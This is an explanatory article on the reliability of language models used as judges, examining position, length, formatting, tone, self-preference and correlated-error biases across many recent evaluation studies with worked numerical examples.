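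When each pair is judged in both orders and contradictory verdicts count as ties, a judge that always picks the first answer produces only ties. This is the right outcome because its verdicts never depended on the answers. When swapping the order flips a verdict, there is no reason to trust one verdict over the other, and keeping only one would let the order decide. Rankings usually count a tie as half a win for each side, so neither chatbot gains from its position.

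A tie, recorded when the judge's two verdicts on a pair disagree, can mean that the answers are equally good or that the judge failed to recognize a clearly better one. Random variation between runs also produces ties. A judge with no position bias that picks the better answer 80% of the time, independently on each call, will be right twice on 64% of pairs, wrong twice on 4%, and contradict itself on 32%. It therefore names a winner on only 68% of pairs, and that winner is correct 94% of the time (64 out of 68).

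Judging each pair of answers in both orders doesn't correct errors unrelated to position. If an answer that wrongly recommends cooling soup slowly sounds more knowledgeable, and the judge prefers it for that reason, the judge will choose it in either position, and the matching verdicts will look like confirmation.

The gains in practice are modest. On 400 MT-Bench pairs, Soumik found that judging in both orders raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 percentage points, but this gain was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons he ran. Adding a rubric and step-by-step reasoning to the prompt, still in both orders, raised agreement by 7.5 points for Flash and 11.5 for Claude Sonnet 4, and both gains remained significant after correction. Some of the improvement may come from the tie rule, because it makes the judge call more ties and people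 called ties on many MT-Bench pairs.

### Verdicts that change from run to run

A language model normally picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most likely word, so many developers assume that a judge's verdicts will be reproducible.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at the default temperature of 1. On average, about 14% of runs went against the judge's own majority verdict. On the median question, the rate was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but it exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 questions for each judge. Yagubyan made the test deliberately hard by choosing pairs in which both answers were good.

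He then estimated how many runs a majority vote needs to match the 50-run majority. Averaged over easy and hard questions, one run matched it 86.6% of the time, three runs about 90%, and eleven runs 95%. On the 15 less stable questions, 15 runs reached only 90%, and even 50 were too few to reach 95%.

Majority voting over repeated runs takes far more runs when the judge's preference is weak. If a judge picks X on 90% of runs, a vote of three runs picks X 97% of the time. If it picks X on 60% of runs, a vote of eleven runs picks X only 75% of the time, and it takes about 65 runs to reach 95%. Paying for 65 runs to learn that a judge leans slightly towards X is rarely worthwhile, and recording a tie or asking an expert would be more sensible. Voting also reduces only the random variation between runs, so any bias in the judge remains.

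Scores also vary between runs. When the same models scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, a single score had a margin of error of about ±1.2 points, while the average gap between the two answers was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. A single score of 9 for one answer and 8 for another is therefore weak evidence that the first is better.

Yagubyan reported that GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favoured answer A on 21 of 29 questions, and read this as position bias. But GPT-4o-mini had written every answer A, so the judge may have been favouring its own answers, as he acknowledges.

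Setting the temperature to 0 cut the share of dissenting runs to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini but only to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) tested four stronger judges at temperature 0 on Google's cloud platform, running each comparison ten times. Ayyagari counted how often two runs disagree, which gives higher figures than Yagubyan's share of dissenting runs. A nine-to-one split, for example, is 20% disagreement but 10% dissent. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, two runs disagreed on 0.13% of verdicts for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 reached 9.7% on another benchmark.

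Verdicts probably change between runs because cloud servers process many users' requests together, and the order in which a chip adds numbers can slightly change the rounding. That is enough to tip a close choice between two words. Ayyagari treats this as a hypothesis and did not test it.

Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and on the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. These differences mostly averaged out in the overall results. For every judge, each chatbot's overall win or loss against the reference model stayed the same between runs, and so did the top-ranked chatbot. The order of closely ranked chatbots was less stable. With Sonnet 4.5 as judge, the top three changed in more than half of the comparisons between runs.

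Haiku's near-perfect stability may not carry over to other set-ups. It was far steadier than Sonnet 4.6 in Ayyagari's tests, but slightly less repeatable than Sonnet 4.6 in Norman and colleagues' tests, where it ranked eleventh of 17 judges. The two studies used different benchmarks and prompts. Norman and colleagues also turned off the reuse of stored replies, while Ayyagari left it on, which he says could have lowered his figures. Developers should therefore measure repeatability on the prompt and service they will use.

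### Rewording the instructions

Two people who want the same thing from a judge will rarely write the same prompt. Yagubyan wrote two versions of his instructions with the same meaning and ran each 20 times on ten questions. The majority verdict changed in five of 20 cases. Some of those changes could be noise, because two batches of 20 runs with identical wording can also disagree when the two answers are close.

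Bellibatlu and colleagues designed *JudgeSense* to separate the effect of rewording a prompt from the variation between identical runs. They gave 25 judges 880 items, each under two wordings, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and ran each wording twice. They measured how often each judge agreed with itself across the two wordings, then subtracted how often it agreed with itself across two runs of the same wording. The difference is the effect of the rewording.

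Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, and on two by more than the threshold the researchers had set for a practically meaningful effect. The largest drop, roughly three times the next, came when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. It was still the largest when the researchers collapsed the scale to two options, so the number of possible scores doesn't fully explain it. Two of the paper's four claims failed once the researchers stopped counting models from the same developer as independent evidence.

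The subtraction can mislead when a judge often contradicts itself on identical prompts. Such a judge has little agreement left to lose, so rewording seems to have almost no effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues saw this when they ran a judge inside an agent, a program that lets a model work through several steps. The judge seemed less sensitive to wording there, but only because it agreed with itself far less often. They therefore don't interpret results for judges that agree with themselves less than 90% of the time.

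RAND, an American research organisation, kept the judge's instructions the same in *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) and changed the work the judge read, for example by paraphrasing it. On student essays marked from 1 to 6, four judges averaged 60% on the paraphrased essays. But they averaged only 37.5% on a test that repeated essays unchanged, so the 40% they lost on paraphrases can't be attributed to the new wording. Each test also used only about ten essays, so a single essay could move a judge's result by ten points. The judges did struggle more with the six-point scale than with yes-or-no questions about harmful content, which fits the *JudgeSense* result on coherence.

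### Where the remaining errors matter

Position bias is easy to fix in an average over many comparisons. Randomly shuffling the order turns a systematic error into noise, which a larger sample reduces. The bias remains when a developer keeps the order fixed, as in Ayyagari's main experiment, which always placed the reference model's answer first. Since every chatbot came second, position bias would push all their win rates in the same direction. Their ranking would mostly stay the same, but a claim that a particular chatbot beats the reference might be wrong. The effect of prompt wording is harder to average out, because most developers write one prompt and use it throughout.

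Unstable verdicts are useful for deciding which items need human review. If a verdict changes when a developer swaps the order of the answers, reruns the judge or rewords the prompt, the judge can't settle that item, and the developer can pass it to an expert. This method misses errors that the judge makes consistently. Qwen 3 8B rarely changes its verdicts between runs but performs close to chance on JudgeBench, so rerunning it would send almost nothing to the expert.

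Sign-off usually concerns a single piece of work, so there is no second answer to swap it with. Run-to-run variation then matters most, especially if people can resubmit the same work. A borderline discharge letter that a judge approves on 30% of runs has an 83% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A hospital could stop people from resubmitting until they get a pass by fixing the number of runs in advance and counting them all, but someone would still have to read the borderline letter.

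## Length, formatting and confident wording

Shuffling the order of two answers turns position bias into noise, but it doesn't remove bias toward length, layout or tone, because these are features of the answers themselves. If a judge favors long replies with headings, a chatbot that always writes them has an advantage on every question, whichever position its answer is in.

These preferences are also harder to call mistakes, because each resembles a good reason for preferring an answer. Adding "it keeps for three or four days" to the advice about shallow containers makes the answer longer and better. Adding "proper storage is an important part of home cooking" only makes it longer, but a judge with a verbosity bias rewards that too. Numbered steps can help a cook follow a procedure, but headings and bold type don't help in a two-sentence answer. Confident wording is a merit if the writer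 is usually right when sounding sure, but it is uninformative if the writer sounds equally sure about everything.

### Keeping the content fixed

To tell bias from good judgment, researchers change how an answer is written, keep its claims the same, and check whether the verdict moves:

1. Record the judge's verdict on a pair of answers.
2. Rewrite one answer so that only its length, layout or tone changes.
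3. Ask for a verdict on the new pair.
4. Ask again about the original pair, to see how often the verdict changes anyway.

Some verdicts change even when a judge sees the same text again, so researchers subtract those changes from the number that change after a rewrite, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did for reworded prompts. If 26 of 100 verdicts change after the rewrite and 10 change on a repeat, the rewrite accounts for at least 16, because a random change sometimes cancels one that the rewrite caused.

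Researchers also have to choose which answer to rewrite. If they pad only the worse answers, they can catch a judge biased toward padding, but a judge biased against it will still pick the better answers and look unbiased. Detecting that bias requires padding the better answers too.

The best-known collection of such tests is CALM (Jiayi Ye and colleagues, 2025), which covers twelve biases. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff reran nine of the twelve in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026), using seven LLM judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and five current models. They left out the other three, which concern a judge's own reasoning or answers. They also added padding and fake references to the better answer as well as the worse one. The prompt told every judge to ignore the answers' order and length and the assistants' names.

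The figures below show how many verdicts per 100 changed, minus the number that change when the same judgment is repeated. For broken reasoning, where a good judge should change its verdict, they instead show how many flaws the judge missed.

| What the researchers changed | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five 2026 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone in either answer | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |
| Invented reference on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
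| Invented reference on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 |
| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Order of the answers | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Famous model's name on the worse answer | 10 | 6 | 1 to 6 |
| Irrelevant note about one assistant | 4 | 5 | 1 to 7 |
| Note giving an assistant's identity, such as "refugee" | 4 | 3 | 0 to 2 |
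| Broken reasoning that still reaches the right result | 35 | 1 | 2 to 10 |

Averaged over all the tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 14.0 verdicts per 100, GPT-4o 8.7 and the median 2026 judge 9.7. By this measure, judges have not become less biased since GPT-4o, but different features now affect their verdicts. Answer order, claims of majority support and famous names have little effect on the 2026 models, while tone, references and padding on the better answer have a large effect. These large effects are errors only if the rewrites changed nothing but the presentation.

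### Length

Early studies found that LLM judges favored long answers. According to Lukassen and colleagues, Keita Saito and colleagues reported in 2023 that the judges favored them more than people do. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues proposed a length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares chatbots' answers. It adjusts the win rates afterwards by estimating how often a chatbot would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. This works for rankings but can't correct an individual verdict. It may also remove credit that a chatbot earned by including useful detail.

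By June 2026 judges' bias toward longer answers seemed to have nearly disappeared. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length of two MT-Bench answers and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges they tested. They contrasted this with 2023 studies in which length and style explained 20% to 40% of the variation in verdicts. They concluded that people who validate judges no longer need to make verbosity bias their top priority when they use a standard pairwise prompt, but warned that they had tested only one such prompt.

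A near-zero correlation between answer length and verdict is evidence against a strong general preference for longer answers on MT-Bench. Padding could still affect the verdicts, because the answers differ in content as well as length. Suppose the longer answer adds only filler in 150 of 200 pairs and something useful in the other 50. A perfect judge would pick the longer answer 50 times. A judge that also picks the padded answer in a third of the 150 pairs would pick the longer answer 100 times, or half the time, so its verdicts would look unrelated to length although 50 of them are wrong. Detecting this bias would require comparing the correlation with the same figure for careful human raters.

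The 21 correlations are also surprisingly close to zero. With about 2,400 pairs, chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.02 in either direction, yet 17 of the judges were below 0.005. The judges saw the same pairs and mostly agreed, so a single chance result may have affected them all. The cause may also be how the calculation combined the two orders in which each judge saw each pair. If it recorded the verdict by answer but the length difference by position, a consistent judge's two verdicts would cancel out, and the correlation would be near zero whatever the judge preferred. The published definition is not specific enough to rule this out.

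Soumik tested for length bias in *Judging the Judges*, the April 2026 study of ways to reduce bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote short answers to 50 questions, averaging 64 words, and longer versions averaging 178 words that added elaboration but no new facts. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. Soumik scored bias as the share of verdicts for the longer text minus the share for the shorter one, so a judge that always picks the longer text scores 1 and one that always picks the shorter scores −1.

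All five of Soumik's judges were also among the 21 that Norman and colleagues tested, so the two studies can be compared directly. The last two columns show Soumik's scores when the judge had to reason step by step, and when it also used a rubric and judged each pair in both orders.

| Judge | Correlation on MT-Bench | Preference for longer text, simple prompt | With reasoning | With reasoning, rubric and both orders |
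|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly prefer the longer text, and the correlations do not show this. The other differences are less certain because, with 50 pairs, a score of about 0.25 in either direction can arise by chance. Soumik's description of Claude as preferring concise answers therefore has very little support. His pairs were also imperfect, since in 16 of them the intended expansion was shorter than the original. He scored each verdict by which text was actually longer, so in those pairs the extra words may not be filler.

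He also tested whether the judges prefer a longer answer when the extra length adds content. In 25 further pairs, one answer was complete and the other was the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. With the simple prompt, the five judges picked the complete one 88% to 100% of the time. Llama and Gemini can therefore recognise fuller content, but they also reward length that adds nothing.

Newer models seem to have moved the other way, toward penalizing padding. In the October 2026 rerun, the padding test used mathematics and science problems, each with two correct answers, one clear and one deliberately less clear. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the clear answer, the typical 2026 judge's accuracy fell from 97% to 85%. When they padded the less clear answer, accuracy hardly changed. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the opposite pattern. Its accuracy fell from 86% to 72% when the less clear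 answer was padded and rose to 95% when the clear one was.

Penalizing padding isn't necessarily a bias. The clear answers were better partly because they were concise, and padding removes some of that advantage, so a careful reader might also change a few verdicts. But the prompt told the judges to disregard length, and the alternative was an answer written to be hard to follow. Without human verdicts on the same pairs, nobody can say how many of the lost 12 points are mistakes. The result does show that a correction meant for judges that favor length could worsen the verdicts of a judge that now penalizes it.

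### Formatting

Formatting produced the largest effects in Soumik's study. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote two versions of the same content for each of 50 questions, ten each from mathematics, coding, factual questions, creative writing and following instructions. One used markdown, a simple markup for headings, bullet points and bold type, and the other was plain prose. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, so position can't explain a preference.

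On the same scale from −1 to 1, the preference for markdown was 0.10 for GPT-4o, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If there are no ties, a score of 0.76 means the markdown version won 88% of comparisons against an answer with the same content.

To check whether markdown is simply easier to read, Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs themselves. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-4o, 73% for Llama, 83% for Claude, and 90% and 97% for the two Gemini models. The two people agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would give, so they seem to have had no shared preference for the judges to reflect. Two readers, one of them the study's author, are weak evidence about readers in general. But even if the true human figure were 70%, the top of the likely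 range, three of the five judges would be well above it.

Some of the preference for markdown may be reasonable, since layout can make the steps in mathematics easier to follow. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time for mathematics, but for creative writing Gemini scored only 0.25, Claude scored 0, and GPT-4o preferred prose, at −0.45. Soumik accepts that the judges may be responding to a real advantage on technical questions.

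His test also measures how often a judge prefers markdown, not how strongly. When two answers have the same content, a slight preference is enough to decide every comparison. A judge that used formatting only to break ties would score close to 1 but do little harm when one answer was clearly better. The scores therefore matter most for rankings of closely matched chatbots, where many pairs are near ties and a chatbot's usual formatting can decide the order.

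Soumik tested whether surface appeal can outweigh quality, using 200 items from LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky answer pairs. In each pair, one answer is clearly better and the other has features that make it look good. With the simple prompt, the five judges' accuracy ranged from 67% (Llama) to 84% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Some errors may have causes other than surface appeal, but an expert would have little trouble with most of these pairs.

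### Which remedies worked

Having the judge reason step by step before its verdict was the most useful remedy for formatting bias. It lowered the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4, though both preferences remained strong. It also raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87%. GPT-4o and Llama gained three to four points, which was not statistically significant, and the Gemini models' accuracy hardly changed.

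Judging each pair in both orders changed the formatting scores by no more than 0.06. On LLMBar, it turned some correct verdicts into ties, which lowered accuracy by 11 points for GPT-4o, 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.5 for Llama.

Combining reasoning, a rubric and showing the answers in both orders produced the largest gains in agreement with people on MT-Bench. The combination left Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for markdown almost unchanged, at 0.74, and raised Claude's to 0.73. It also cut Llama's accuracy on LLMBar from 67% to 54%. Changing the prompt can therefore make a judge agree with people more often without making it less biased. None of the remedies reduced the preference for longer text in all five judges.

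Soumik recommends putting all answers into the same format before judging, or telling the judge to ignore formatting, though neither was among the nine set-ups he compared. Converting everything to plain text is more promising because it removes the difference. But it also removes helpful formatting, such as a table of storage times, so it works better for comparing content than for deciding what to publish. An instruction is easier to add but may not be enough, since the 2026 judges still reacted to padding after a prompt told them to disregard length.

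### Hedges and certainty

A judge should reward answers that accurately convey how reliable their claims are. Developers increasingly train language models to express how certain they are with phrases such as "I think" or "I'm certain", which researchers call epistemic markers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that measures how these phrases affect judges, both when they grade one answer and when they compare two. All the judges, including GPT-4o, were biased against answers with epistemic markers, especially those expressing uncertainty. Markers of certainty did not help either, so the safest way to get a high score was to state every claim without a marker.

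Penalising a hedge can be right for a single answer but wrong as a general rule. Suppose a chatbot is unsure about some food-storage questions and gets 70% of them right. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability a speaker gives a claim and the truth (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower is better. A chatbot that states every answer as certain scores 0 when right and 1 when wrong, an average of 0.30. One that says it is 70% sure scores 0.09 when right and 0.49 when wrong, an average of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The hedging chatbot is the better adviser, although the certain one scores better on the 70% of questions they get right.

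A judge that can identify the right answer can therefore prefer a flat statement when the claim is true, but it should prefer a hedged one when the claim is false, because "I think it keeps ten days" might prompt a cook to check. A judge that marks down hedges in both cases favours overconfident mistakes. If developers train a chatbot on that judge's verdicts, the chatbot will learn to drop its hedges. The EMBER judges date from 2024, and CALM has no test for hedging, so the 2026 rerun doesn't show whether current models still mark down hedges this way.

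### Emotional tone and invented references

In CALM's test of tone, GPT-4-Turbo rewrote an answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful without changing its conclusion. Adding emotion to the better answer cut the typical 2026 judge's accuracy from 97% to 30%, while adding it to the worse answer had almost no effect. Lukassen and colleagues found a similar drop, from 99% to 42%, in typed decision models, which are cheaper judges that return a probability for each option without an explanation.

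The 30% probably doesn't measure the judges' mistakes, because some rewrites may have made the answer worse. One angry answer to a sum about the price of two cars includes a question about having to "spell it out" for the reader. A teacher might well prefer a slangy but friendly explanation with the same result. The two answers originally differed only in clarity and coherence, and an emotional rewrite can reduce both. When a rewrite changed one 2026 judge's verdict, it changed another's 81% of the time, compared with 10% when the first verdict had stayed the same. Some rewrites therefore changed nearly every judge's verdict and others almost none, which would make sense if some had made the answer worse. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only human verdicts on the same items could show whether the judges were wrong.

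Tests that use invented references have a similar problem. GPT-4-Turbo made up a book, web address or quotation for each answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo was more likely to choose an answer that had one, while GPT-4o and all the 2026 judges were less likely to. Adding a made-up reference to the better answer lowered the typical 2026 judge's accuracy from 67% to 31%, and adding one to the worse answer raised it to 89%. Neither change shows much about how well the judges assess content, because an expert who noticed an invented quotation, such as one attributed to Nelson Mandela about a bird leaving its nest, would mark the answer down too. A test of whether judges penalize references in general would need to use real ones.

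Judges are now less likely to vote for an answer that cites made-up sources, which is probably an improvement since GPT-3.5 Turbo for anyone worried about false authority. They may be detecting implausible references, though, and a plausible reference attached to a false claim is harder to catch. Writers who want approval can also write text to manipulate a judge, so tests on ordinary answers may understate the risk in those cases.

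Some judges will even approve a fluent answer when they have nothing to check it against. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) had 26 models score answers to questions about pictures from 1 to 10, then score them again with the question removed and the picture replaced by a black image. Gemini 3 Pro lowered its scores by 99% of the maximum possible amount, and Claude Opus 4.5 by 92%. GPT-5.1 lowered them by only 20%, which would take an answer from 9 to about 7.4. When Lee and colleagues supplied an unrelated question instead, GPT-5.1 lowered its scores by the full amount. It penalized answers that didn't match the question but mostly accepted them when the evidence was missing.

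### Human raters are swayed too

According to Lukassen and colleagues, a 2024 study by Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues found that fake references and rich formatting swayed human judges as well as language models. Length can also influence teachers marking essays and physicians grading clinical answers.

A model judge can therefore agree with people because both have the same weakness. Here both favour references that nobody checked, much as conference committees favour fluent papers. Soumik's comparison has the same limit, because he counted a model's preference for markdown as bias only where it was stronger than his human readers' preference. His measure suits a developer who wants to know what users will like, but judging whether the soup is safe requires a different standard, such as the verdicts of inspectors who looked up the reference and checked the storage time.

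## Preference for its own output and errors shared between models

Even when two answers have the same format and no padding, a judge may favour the one it wrote. This bias is called self-preference, and its size is how much higher the judge rates its own output than independent experts do. Developers often use one model both to write answers and to judge them, so the bias would skew every such comparison in the same direction.

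Suppose the owner of the cooking website asks model X to compare its own answers with model Y's on 100 questions, and X picks its own 70 times. If food-safety inspectors also prefer X's answers 70 times, X is the better chatbot and its self-rating is fair. If the inspectors prefer X's answers 55 times, X overrates itself by 15 points, and if they prefer X's answers 80 times, it underrates itself by 10. X's verdicts are the same in all three cases, so the owner needs the inspectors' verdicts to tell which case applies.

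In *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers, even though it favoured them more than a rival model did. It picked its own answers over Llama 3.1 70B's 52.3% of the time, while Llama, judging the same pairs, picked Qwen's 50.0% of the time. A vote of three unrelated models, used in place of experts, favoured Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. On 100 comparisons between two Llama models, the three models' vote matched human annotators' choices 74% of the time and gave a similar overall win rate (66% against 63%).

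Raw agreement between judges can also be a misleading sign of favouritism. In *TensorBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both checked the work of coding agents. They agreed on 95.5% of the runs by an agent from GPT-5.5's own family and on 79.1% of the other agents' runs, which suggested that GPT-5.5 was judging that agent differently. But both judges called nearly all of that agent's runs clean, so they were likely to agree by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was lower for that agent's runs than for the others.

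### Why a judge might prefer its own text

A judge may favour its own text because it recognises the text as its own. If so, it would have no reason to favour a related model's text unless it mistook that text for its own, and disguising the author would solve the problem.

A judge may also prefer its own output because the text is familiar. A language model gives a high probability to text that resembles what it would have written, and Dietz and colleagues suggest that judges in effect treat this probability as quality. If so, a judge would favour any text that resembles its own, whoever wrote it, and rewording the answers should weaken the preference.

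The judge may also share the standards of the model that wrote the answer. If training teaches a chatbot to open with a safety warning, the same model will favor answers that open with one when it acts as a judge. Rewording the answer doesn't remove this preference, which concerns what the answer contains, so the developer needs a judge with different training or a human reviewer.

The best-known evidence that models recognise their own writing comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarise 2,000 news articles, then showed each model its own summary beside one by another model or a person. They asked separately which summary was better and which the model had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. The researchers asked each question with the summaries in both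 orders and averaged the results. This mattered because swapping the order reversed GPT-4's preference in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%.

The researchers had no human ratings of the summaries, so they compared the models' self-ratings with each other. If two judges had the same view of the summaries, their self-ratings would add up to 100%. If GPT-4 rates its own summaries at 60% against GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 rates its own at 55% on the same pairs, the total is 115%. The actual totals were above 100%, so at least one model in each pair favoured its own summaries, though the total doesn't show which one or why.

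In "LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations", researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. Training on 500 articles raised accuracy above 90%. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was linear. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same pattern. The researchers also labelled the summaries with their sources and then swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of news articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary labelled with their own name. Swapping the labels had no clear effect on the other set or on Llama 2.

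Panickssery and colleagues presented this correlation as evidence that recognition causes self-preference, but acknowledged that it doesn't prove it. Training a model to spot its own summaries probably also makes it more sensitive to familiar wording, so either could explain the self-preference. The label test shows that a judge can respond to a name, which is a separate problem from recognising unlabelled text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that the label effect persists in newer models. Developers can avoid this effect by removing the names.

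Later evidence favours familiarity, or something close to it, as the explanation. Chen and colleagues had a third model rewrite both answers in the same lively style. Llama 3.1 8B's excess preference for its own answers then fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), the probability a judge assigned to a text explained much of the judge's preference for text from its own model family. Neither result rules out shared standards as the explanation, though, because an answer that meets a model's standards is also one the model would be likely to write.

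### How much remains when quality is controlled

A model usually judges worst on the questions it answers worst. If it gets a mathematics problem wrong, it may also be unable to tell a wrong solution from a right one, and it will then pick its own wrong solution about half the time without any favouritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two causes by swapping the author:

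1. Find a question on which the judge's own answer is worse than a rival's, and record how likely the judge is to vote for its own.
2. Replace its answer with another model's answer that is also worse than the rival's.
3. Record how likely the judge is to vote for the replacement.
4. Subtract the second figure from the first. Only the remainder can be preference for its own work.

They rebuilt four earlier studies this way, with 37,448 comparisons, and only 10.4% of the self-preference that the original methods would have reported remained. In the rebuilt news-summary test, GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's. More self-preference remained on general-knowledge questions, where Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 65% of the time, and 23 points of that were left after the subtraction.

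The models in that study are old, and its control may hide a judge's preference for its own model family, because some of the replacement answers it subtracts may have come from that family. Still, the result is a strong reason to distrust older self-preference figures made without such a control.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models, many of them from 2025. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every model's answers to 100 requests on a ten-point scale, and answers scored within 0.25 points of each other counted as equally good. Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones, with each pair shown in both orders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in both orders in 19% of pairs. When it judged pairs by other models, it chose any given answer in both orders 42% of the time. The difference, −23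 points, is its self-preference score. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored +23 and LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, scored +31. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three did neither.

These scores are less precise than they look. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, which is more than the margin for calling two answers equal. Three human experts grouped the answers by quality and matched the automatic classification on 79.8% of deliberately difficult pairs. The comparison with other models' answers also corrects only for how often a judge makes a firm choice, so a judge that favours numbered steps and also writes them will still appear to prefer its own answers. Even so, the results vary too widely to support a general claim that LLM judges favour their own work.

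Yang and colleagues had the judge pick a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, so most of it remained.

### Preference for the whole family

*Play Favorites* and *PRIMEAPE* tested whether judges also favour answers from related models. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models from their own developer, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) comes closest to the definition above because it starts from human labels. It measures how much more often a judge prefers a related model than people do, then subtracts the same excess for six control judges to remove preferences that LLM judges share, such as a liking for markdown. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6 percentage points (likely range 5.3 to 10.1) and Claude 3 Opus by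 6.3. An excess of 7.6 points would raise a true win rate of 46% to nearly 54%.

Most other 2026 studies also found that judges favour their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* found this preference in all four families it tested. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked eight unlabelled answers to medical questions, and judges placed their own family's answers 1.27 positions higher than outside judges did. The effect was no weaker for the family than for the exact model, where the difference was 1.22 positions. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) covers judges that also read images, and in nine of its twelve comparisons within the Qwen family, the judge favoured the related model. The exception is Soumik's *Judging the Judges*, where judges did not consistently favour their own family across 50 pairs of Gemini and Claude answers. However, 50 pairs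 are too few to detect an effect of seven points.

Developers can act on this bias without knowing its cause. Dietz and colleagues recommend judging with a family of models that none of the systems under test use, but they warn that overlapping training data may preserve some of the bias.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

A judge model from another company can still approve a bad answer because it would have given the same answer itself. Suppose a chatbot advises leaving soup on the counter overnight because many web pages recommend it. A judge trained on the same pages may approve this advice. Hiding the author's name, rewording the text, or reserving one model family for judging would not expose the error.

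*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are, mainly by counting how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Excluding questions that either model got right prevents two good models from looking alike merely because both are often correct. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that the 2025 study covered more than 350 models, and that they agreed 60% of the time on some benchmarks.

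The overlap in errors was larger between models that came from the same developer, shared an underlying architecture, or were individually more accurate. Some of it reflects the questions, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and people would choose it too. The overlap still matters for judging, because a judge needs to catch mistakes that look right.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how similar models are, adjusting for their accuracy and counting the answers they got right as well as their errors, along with the probabilities they gave each option. It found that LLM judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, which makes self-preference the extreme case of a broader preference for similar models. It also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve.

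Shared errors are a more serious problem for the second premise than self-preference. A developer can measure a judge's preference for one model family and choose a different judge, but shared errors occur across families, and agreement between judges hides them.

### How many judges a jury is worth

The case for using several models as a jury depends on their mistakes being independent. If five judges are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time when they always make the same mistakes. In the second case, four of the judges add cost without improving accuracy.

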